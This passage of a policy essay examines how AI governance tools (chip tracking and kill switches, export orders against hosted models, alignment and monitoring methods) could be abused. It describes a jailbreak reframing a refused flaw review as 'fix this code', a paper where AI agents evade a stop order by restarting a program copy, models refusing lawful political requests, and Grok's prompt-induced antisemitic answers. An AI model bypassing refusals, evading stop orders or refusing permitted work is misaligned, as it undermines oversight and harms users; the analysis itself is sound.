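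The spare capability in the telephone and camera systems was mostly a by-product, but O'Gara and colleagues recommend creating it on purpose. They want researchers to develop a range of mechanisms now and let companies and governments decide later whether to use any of them. They argue that hardware changes take a long time to reach commercial production, so if a government waited for an emergency, the chips in use would lack the functions it needed. They admit that researchers cannot yet foresee all the policy uses of these tools or tell whether those uses will be desirable.

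This is a reasonable argument for research and also close to a definition of a capability overhang. Other people will decide how to use the options that researchers create. Flexibility makes a mechanism more valuable to a careful regulator in 2035, but also more dangerous under a reckless one. O'Gara and colleagues do make privacy one of their goals and warn that governments could use badly implemented mechanisms to suppress legitimate activities.

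Developing a mechanism doesn't require installing it, though. A tested design kept in the laboratory leaves much less to misuse than a switch in a million working chips. It would also be less useful in an emergency, because manufacturers would still need time to produce chips that contain it. AI chips become obsolete faster than a population register, so if manufacturers stopped including a function, most of the overhang would probably disappear as data centres replaced their equipment.

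### Washington, Nvidia and Beijing

Supporters of location checks point to the smuggling of AI chips. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that the company had complied with export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing the controls.

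The best argument for the checks is that the alternatives are less targeted. O'Gara and colleagues suggested that if the American government could see where chips had ended up, it might not need to extend export controls to the countries that smugglers use as a route to China. In November 2026 the government did extend them, citing the risk of diversion. The same rule that covers remote access added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. An honest company in Malaysia might well accept a chip that reports its location if it otherwise couldn't get one.

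Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would require location verification on exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law, require exporters to report diversion or tampering, and direct the Commerce Department to study further measures. The toughest option under discussion would make a chip signal its location whenever it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). On 12 November, the Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill.

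The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that location checks are impossible, even if customer-installed software is easier to evade than a function in the chip.

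Nvidia's more serious objection is to remote control. In an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He accepted tools such as phone-finding software because the user chooses and controls them. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in reassuring foreign buyers, but security engineers make the same argument about wiretaps. The argument is strongest against adjustable caps and licences, and much weaker against a check that only reports. Fleet Intelligence still fits Reber's rule against kill switches, but the neoclouds that must now use it no longer have the choice that he said made such tools acceptable.

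Reber's post came after the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one.

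The Chinese government has its own reasons to favour domestic chips, so its suspicion may have been partly convenient. But it had some basis, since members of Congress were proposing to add tracking. An overhang can have effects because people believe in it, as with the Red Crescent workers in Syria who feared how the Assad government would see their data. Buyers who expect a hidden switch will look for chips from another country, and the American government will then have less control over the chips they use. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of "decoupling" among the ways controls could defeat themselves.

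### Can a design prevent selective use?

Some proposals try to remove the holder's power to choose a victim or ask a different question.

One approach is for each check to disclose a single fact. A location check could return only "inside the permitted area" instead of a distance, and a protected part of the chip could examine a developer's training data and release only a yes or no. This would keep commercial secrets from the regulator. Repeated checks could still reveal more, since testing a chip's location against a few overlapping areas would soon show which building it was in. An owner could guard against this by accepting only a published version of the checking program, but a government could require the owner to accept a new version to get its next permit.

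Simple location checks are nearly ready because they need little more than existing signatures and timing, but private checks on training are much further off. The H100 can encrypt data passing between one chip and the rest of its server, but a large training run splits its data across thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues list reliable checks across that many chips as an open problem.

Another approach is to require several parties to approve a rule. Sastry and colleagues give multiparty control of risky training runs as an example. James Petrie, who co-wrote the workshop paper, has worked with others on a design in which a secure processor beside each AI chip enforces a set of rules and accepts new ones only if enough parties sign them. Governments that distrust each other could each hold a key, which should work better than the Clipper chip's arrangement, which split the key between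 two agencies of one government. The governments could still agree on a bad rule, and the company that makes the secure processor might be able to bypass them all. The design is at the research stage, and it depends on hardware that can resist tampering by a state with physical possession of the chip.

Requiring more signatures makes a shutdown harder if chips run until enough parties sign to stop them, but easier if chips run only while enough parties keep signing, because any one of those parties can refuse.

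Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a system of the second kind in January 2025. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI began to look catastrophically dangerous. Industrial AI chips would need signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one without military ties, to keep running. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so nobody could switch off one company or country and leave the others running. To stop the bodies from passing signatures privately to favoured owners, the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger.

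This removes most of the overhang in offline licensing. A president who wanted to punish one company could do it only by stopping his own country's data centres too, and everyone would notice. But because all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could halt the world's industrial AI chips, or threaten to. A stoppage could also happen by accident. If each body had, to invent a figure, a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, independently of the others, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be about 14%. If any two signatures were enough, it would be about 0.02%, and a deliberate stop would need two bodies to refuse. The difference between the two rules would be large for any small chance of failure.

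The all-or-none rule also cannot enforce the export controls that governments currently want, which are selective and allow a chip to work for a company in Texas but not for one in Shenzhen. Buterin's system could support a worldwide pause, but it couldn't stop smuggling. A government that adopted it would probably also want location checks or licences, which would restore the power to disable some users' chips and not others'. A country with a large stock of older chips, or its own chip factories, could ignore the pause. No manufacturer sells chips with such a system, and no organisations currently serve as the three bodies that would sign for them.

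## Could powers to test and halt AI models be turned against their developers?

If an AI model runs on its developer's servers, a government can stop it by giving the developer an order, without putting a switch in any chip. The US government gave such an order in June 2026, ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models.

### From voluntary review to a worldwide shutdown

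Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, requires officials to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack computers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, and the government helps choose which partners get them early.

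The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the disclaimer covers only the section on the voluntary scheme. Other clauses preserve agencies' existing powers and give nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred access by "any foreign national", including people in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. It gave no details of the security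 concern behind the order. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

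### How export law reached a hosted model

The government has not published the June order, so lawyers have had to infer its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely relied on the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Three features of those rules explain much of the order:

1. They cover "technology", which includes information as well as goods, so a company may need a licence to send a design abroad.
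2. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule would explain why the order covered Anthropic's own staff.
3. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

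It is much less clear what Anthropic exports when someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, are the closest match to ordinary technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and not customers. Some of the model's answers might count, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as certain hacking tools. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, which Anthropic's filters already try to do. To keep foreigners out altogether, the government had to treat any use of the model as an export or argue that the filters were too unreliable.

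Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the power to send these letters as applying to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

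Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so it never tested this reading of the law. But one of its customers, a legal technology company called Legion, did sue. Legion complained that losing the models had hurt its Canadian teams, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

### Security fear or political pressure?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a "highly credible trusted partner", reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration turned to export controls as a last resort, after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

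According to the think tank CEPA (2026), researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. When the model refused, they bypassed the refusal by asking it to "fix this code" instead. A repair shows where the flaw was, so this request can help an attacker as well as a defender.

Anthropic answered that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. This is good evidence that these flaws were not an emergency, but it doesn't show what the same request would have produced on harder code, where a stronger model has a greater advantage. Anthropic's 12 June statement had mentioned only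 minor, known flaws, not the exploit code, though the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence by then.

Critics suspected political pressure because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. CEPA sees a pattern of officials increasing the pressure each time Anthropic declines a request. It also reports Anthropic's claim, which contradicts Sacks's account, that officials gave the company a 90-minute ultimatum and never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

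There isn't enough public evidence to choose between these explanations. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, as one would expect if security was the main concern. But the government also obtained promises about future models, which went beyond fixing the flaw. Neither side has published the communications that would show whether Anthropic refused to help. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) allows that the concern may have been legitimate, or the response misguided or disproportionate. The explanations are also compatible, since officials may have been sincerely worried and also quicker to act against a company they disliked.

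In either case, an administration with a grudge and no security concern could have sent the same letter. Using the power this way would have taken almost no money or time, because Anthropic operated the servers and could turn the models off within hours. The main drawback was public exposure, since hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. A future order may draw less attention. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can sort its users that way, an order could cut off only foreigners, and Americans would have less reason to notice or object.

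### Licensing without a licensing law

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company did not believe that this "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI had received no export order, but it had just seen the government impose one on a competitor.

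The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because companies now expect to need approval whatever the executive order says. The center opposes Trump on most issues, but the free-market Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it.

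Unpublished rules would make favouritism easy. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, while leaving out the Democrats. A president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor he had invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank, warned before the June order that a government that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, at first perhaps for the public good and later to restrict speech.

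Testing creates an overhang even if officials never block a release. The NSA both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones, so a model good enough at hacking to need its review is also useful to it. Thirty days of early access would let the agency use the model to look for weaknesses in other countries' systems before the owners of those systems could use it to find and fix the weaknesses themselves. The executive order mentions limits on "use" and disclosure but left agencies and developers to define them.

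Foreign customers now have the same reason to worry as foreign buyers of chips that might contain an off switch. After the shutdown, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

### Proposals to slow or halt development

Some of the people most exposed to these powers want the government to have more of them. Days before the export order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.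 In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

He published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November. He wants mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators inside the laboratories and government authority to block risky training, but not a general pause. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

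A power to block training would be easier to abuse quietly than the power the government used in June. When Fable 5 disappeared, its users noticed at once, and Anthropic could run the disputed test on other companies' models. If a training run were halted, there would be no users to notice and no finished model for outsiders to test, and the developer might be unable to describe the problem without disclosing commercial secrets or dangerous information. Evaluators inside the laboratories would also learn each company's plans in more detail than a cloud provider's customer records contain.

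Sacks objects to any approval system. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he argued for using product liability to discipline developers instead. Liability gives officials little power to misuse, because injured people bring the cases and courts decide them. But it works mainly after the harm, and a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any company could pay for. Sacks also defended the export order, so he evidently accepts that the government must sometimes stop a model. Relying on liability and emergency orders would leave the decision to stop a model to whichever officials can find a law that lets them do it.

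Sacks also complained that safety rules starting at 10^25 operations of training would burden smaller developers and help the big laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Leading models use about 100 times that much computing.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Anthropic as Sacks does, though the two have little else in common. He agrees that competition is pushing companies to take risks, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. If the leading company helps write the tests, it could use them against its competitors even if the government bears them no ill will.

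A higher threshold would answer Sacks's objection but make unequal treatment easier. If a rule covers only about five companies, officials can apply it to all of them and still affect just one by choosing a test that only its model fails. A lower threshold would give the government power over more of the industry but make it harder to single out one company.

### Which limits would make misuse harder?

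Published criteria would let a developer check an order against them. Officials have reason to keep some hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But officials could still publish the level of danger that justifies each response. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how far a bypass exceeds existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

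On Anthropic's account, "fix this code" would score low on the first two criteria. It would probably score high on the last, discoverability, since anyone can type it. Officials who cared most about discoverability could still have justified a drastic order, so the criteria would need to specify how much each score counts. They should also match the response to the danger. The eventual remedy in June was a better filter, which also refused more harmless coding requests. A rule requiring officials to try the mildest effective remedy first might have avoided the shutdown.

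Equal treatment means applying the same test to every model with similar abilities. If the Commerce Department had been required to test GPT-5.5 before banning Fable 5, it would have had to explain why Fable 5 was a national emergency when GPT-5.5 was still on sale. Deadlines should also be the same for everyone. If a law let officials choose a waiting period between 60 and 90 days, they could give one company a month's lead over another without rejecting either company's model.

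Judicial review works only if it is quick and companies are willing to sue. The government lifted the June order after 18 days, whereas in the Pentagon dispute a court took about four weeks to suspend the government's measures. A developer that will need approval for its next model has good reason not to sue over the current one. HSF Kramer, whose clients include companies in this position, suggests that negotiating may bring faster and better results than litigation. A better rule would put the burden on the government, for example by having an emergency order expire after two weeks unless officials persuaded a judge to extend it. A company would then get a hearing without having to sue.

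The risk of abuse also depends on what happens when the government misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI doesn't finish in time, the developer may go ahead. Officials therefore can't stop a company by delaying its application, as they could with an expiring chip licence. But an understaffed centre would let dangerous models through, so this safeguard against abuse depends on CAISI having enough money to test models properly.

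Some proposals aim to make a stop order impossible to evade. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) analyzes a hypothetical system in which five AI agents run military computing and civilian leaders order a dangerous program to stop. Each agent looks safe when reviewed on its own, starting from the system's normal state. But one agent can label the program critical and make a standby copy, which another agent then restarts. The paper's main remedy is a stop that no agent can override and that also covers copies and successors. The result comes from reasoning by hand about one invented design, not from an experiment.

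An appendix warns that such stops "strengthen whoever holds them". If a ruler already dominates the courts and legislature, an unbreakable stop gives that ruler more control over the machinery. It would also prevent a private developer from keeping a model running while a court considered whether the order was lawful. Sahoo and Shenk recommend that no single office control the stop, the independent evidence of what is running and the separate system for restoring control. They also want every emergency power to have a legal basis, an expiry date and later accountability, but accept that this won't remove the risk where institutions are already captured. In June, one department imposed the order, kept its reasons secret, set the conditions for lifting it and reserved the right to reimpose it.

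### Would a statute be safer than improvisation?

Supporters of legislation reply that governments will stop models anyway, using whatever laws they already have. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the June shutdown on the lack of a standard way to evaluate models and of proportionate remedies. Just Security similarly argued that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no option but to issue one-off private orders. LawAI, a legal research group, wants Congress to replace such improvised powers as soon as possible, and discusses a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as a possible replacement.

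The June case supports them, since Congress would be unlikely to write a law that gave developers less notice, explanation or opportunity to respond than Anthropic got. But a new law protects developers only if it replaces the old powers. If Congress created a careful procedure but left export law alone, an official could still bypass the procedure and restrict a model by letter. In the Pentagon dispute, the government lost under one statute and then won under a broader one. The Center for American Progress therefore proposes disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override for any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used".

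The argument that the government can already improvise these powers is weaker for training than for released models. The government has already shown that it can force an American company to withdraw a model, so a strict and exclusive procedure for withdrawals would reduce its power. Export law could keep foreign researchers away from a model's weights, but it offers no obvious way to stop American staff from training a model on American soil. A statute that allowed officials to halt training would therefore give them a power they don't clearly have now. It would also give them evaluators inside the laboratories who would know when to use that power.

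## Could tools for aligning and monitoring AI be used to control people?

A government that can hold back a model's release can also make that release depend on what the model will say. Chinese rules already require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", and developers there comply using the same methods that developers elsewhere use to stop models from explaining how to build a bomb.

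These alignment methods make an AI model behave as its developer intends. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, call them "purpose-agnostic" because nothing in them determines whether the developer's intention is good. The restricted use is preventing harm, and the capability overhang is everything else that a developer could suppress or slant with the same methods.

Ball and Hackemann worry about censorship, which withholds information, and manipulation, which distorts it. They accept that all alignment suppresses something and that societies disagree about the limits of free speech. So they count a use as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or contest it. The second test is rather loose, since it might cover a company that quietly trained its model to recommend its own products.

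### Filtering the training data

Before training a language model, developers clean the enormous collection of text it will learn from. Simple programs drop duplicates, pages from blocked websites and pages with too many words from a forbidden list. Classifiers, which are programs trained to categorize text, can sort pages by subject or quality. Developers use these filters to remove pornography, unsafe material and personal data.

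A censor could use classifiers to remove every page that mentions a massacre from a model's training data. The model then couldn't describe the event unless later training or the user supplied the facts. Removing an opinion is harder than removing a name or a date, because the classifier has to recognise the opinion in any wording. But better language models are making such classifiers easier to build.

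Filtering takes more resources to misuse than the other methods, because it requires access to the original training process, a high level of skill and enough computing power to retrain the model from scratch. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies were filtering out "problematic" text and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, was developing a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models.

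A model can also end up censored without its developer's help. Researchers have found that Western models censor some answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has heavily influenced the available training text in that script.

### Training on preferences or written principles

After the first stage, a model can continue a piece of text but is not yet a useful assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers as those people would. A standard version fits the scores *r* to this formula:

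P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly. If nine out of ten people prefer a refusal over a bomb recipe, the formula scores the refusal about 2.2 points higher (ln 9). The gap is the same if nine out of ten prefer a refusal over an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A developer can get either result by choosing who compares the answers and telling them what to look for.

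Written principles can replace much of this human work. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles and is then trained on the results. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers. With either method, a developer who wants different behaviour can edit a document and retrain the model without collecting new comparisons.

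This kind of training requires access to the model's weights, as well as moderate to high computing power and skill. Its effects last, but they are shallower than filtering's because the model usually still has the suppressed knowledge, and more training can undo the change.

China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse. About half of the prompts to refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The other half presumably cover more ordinary dangers, so a developer can train a model to refuse both kinds in one process.

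### Controls while the model runs

The easiest controls to add don't change the model. A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the operator puts before every conversation. For safety, it might tell the model not to recommend medication doses to children. Operators also run separate classifiers that check the user's question or the model's answer and block anything forbidden.

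Anyone who operates an AI service can change its system prompt in minutes, with almost no skill or computing power. Ball and Hackemann give the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and the chatbot's tone soon changed. Grok also promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. The changes apparently came from new system prompts. After one instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok gave antisemitic answers, praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust's death toll.

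People can sometimes see output filters working. *Financial Times* journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had flagged the finished text.

Ball and Hackemann compare the three stages as follows:

| Stage | Access needed | Computing power | Skill | Ease of change | Depth of change |
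|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Original training process | Very high | High | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Training on preferences or principles | Model weights | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
| Controls while running | The running service | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

Shallow controls, such as prompt changes, may be the hardest to hold anyone accountable for, because an operator can restore the old prompt before anyone investigates.

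### How often do models refuse political requests?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models: four American, four Chinese and two small models with downloadable weights, one from each country. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity on 18 topics. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which made 216 prompts. The versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

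| Models | Refused when set in China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small downloadable | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

For example, the Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

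Half the requests were for help organising other people, and half were only for help expressing an opinion. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, although three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time when asked to classify the requests.

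When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests were deflections, such as heavily qualified advice or a referral to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about other places was also much smaller in Chinese than in English. An audit that counted only refusals would miss the deflections.

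The evidence for a general difference between Chinese and American models is weaker. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests with equally severe non-political ones. The gap between the two countries' models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, but nearly a quarter of the possible ways of relabelling the eight models as Chinese or American gave a difference at least as large. Leaving out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, eliminated this difference.

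The American models' refusals about China are also a reason not to attribute everything to Chinese regulators. They might come from censored training text, or from caution about users who could go to prison for organising a protest. The study is good evidence that models treat the same request differently when it concerns China, but much weaker evidence about why, because it can't separate the effects of regulation, training data and ordinary safety training.

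### How AI companies look for dangerous users

AI companies also examine what people write to their models. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT:

1. Automated tools scan users' content and behaviour. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and programs that match known files.
2. Trained staff read the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time.
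3. The staff dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal.
4. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have stated a target, means and time.

Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that an earlier version of the policy angered many people when OpenAI disclosed it in August 2025, in the middle of a long post about mental health.

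OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose which countries they went to, how many led to charges or how the number compared with earlier quarters. In one case, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

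A Florida case shows why many people would want such referrals. OpenAI reported a man to the FBI after he described to ChatGPT his plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. He was also harassing her by phone and text message. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on *USA Today*. In both cases the police reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies, which might have shown whether the chatbot had encouraged the user or treated the conversation as fiction.

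Anthropic also refers users to the police. A Florida woman faces a felony charge over violent ideas she described to Claude, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). According to *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026), the arrest report says that safety systems flagged threats against a sheriff's office and that a person then reviewed them, but Anthropic had not confirmed the case. In a consultant's blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals by Anthropic in six weeks and complains that the company has published no threshold for making them.

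Companies also keep conversations, so governments can demand them. OpenAI received 13 demands for the content of users' conversations in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account information only | 57 | 224 | 620 |
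| Content of conversations | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Demands to OpenAI for user content rose elevenfold in a year and a half, though part of the rise must reflect ChatGPT's growth. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 demands for content, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Since January 2026, its policy has been to disclose data only in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, or in response to valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms. Parties to civil lawsuits can also subpoena user data, and OpenAI (2026) promises to notify the user first where it legally can.

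The numbers for Anthropic are much smaller. In the second half of 2025, it received two demands for content, covering eight accounts, and supplied data for both. It received 20 demands for other account data and supplied data for seven. It also received seven requests to preserve data, which American police can use to have an account's data kept for 90 days while they seek a warrant. Anthropic reports secret national-security demands only as a range, which for 2024 was 0 to 99.

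OpenAI probably now refers cases to the police voluntarily more often than governments demand the content of conversations. Governments made 146 such demands in the first half of 2026, or about 73 a quarter, and OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the following quarter. A judge must assess the evidence before issuing a warrant for messages, but OpenAI assesses the evidence itself when it makes a referral.

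### What would have to change to search for dissent?

Very little of the technology would have to change for these tools to be used to control people. A reasoning model that checks conversations against a written policy can check them against a different policy. A blocklist needs only new entries, and a classifier needs new training examples. The overhang is larger than with client-side scanning for known pictures, because these tools can recognise an idea however someone words it.

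Human review is a bigger obstacle, but it protects people less than it seems to. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and one in 100,000 is planning violence. Its scanner catches 99% of those 1,000 people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. That makes 990 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so only about 1% of the people flagged are planning violence, and the company needs staff to review the flags and find them.

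If the scanner looked for criticism of the government instead, with the same error rates, and 5% of users had written some, it would flag 4.95 million critics and 95,000 other people. About 98% of the flags would be correct. These numbers are invented, but at equal error rates, a larger share of flags will be correct whenever dissent is much more common than violence. A government would therefore need few reviewers to compile a list of critics, and even fewer if it didn't mind punishing the wrong people.

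OpenAI's reporting channels can already handle large numbers of reports. In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports, or about 700 a day. The company can also restrict users without involving the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. A company could apply the same penalties to people who kept asking about a banned political party.

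The law is a more serious obstacle, at least in the United States. The Stored Communications Act lets a company voluntarily give messages to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but this exception doesn't cover holding an unpopular opinion. The government would normally need a warrant to get a critic's conversations. A country without such a law could order companies to report dissent.

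An American government would probably start by broadening the definition of danger. If officials called a protest movement terrorist, they could press companies to treat sympathy for it as a warning sign. The criteria for referral are already flexible, so a company could then widen its scanning without amending its published policy, and users would not see the change. The Florida cases became public because they led to arrests and court records. A government that only wanted to identify its critics would not need to arrest them, so its monitoring might never become public.

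### How much do alignment methods add?

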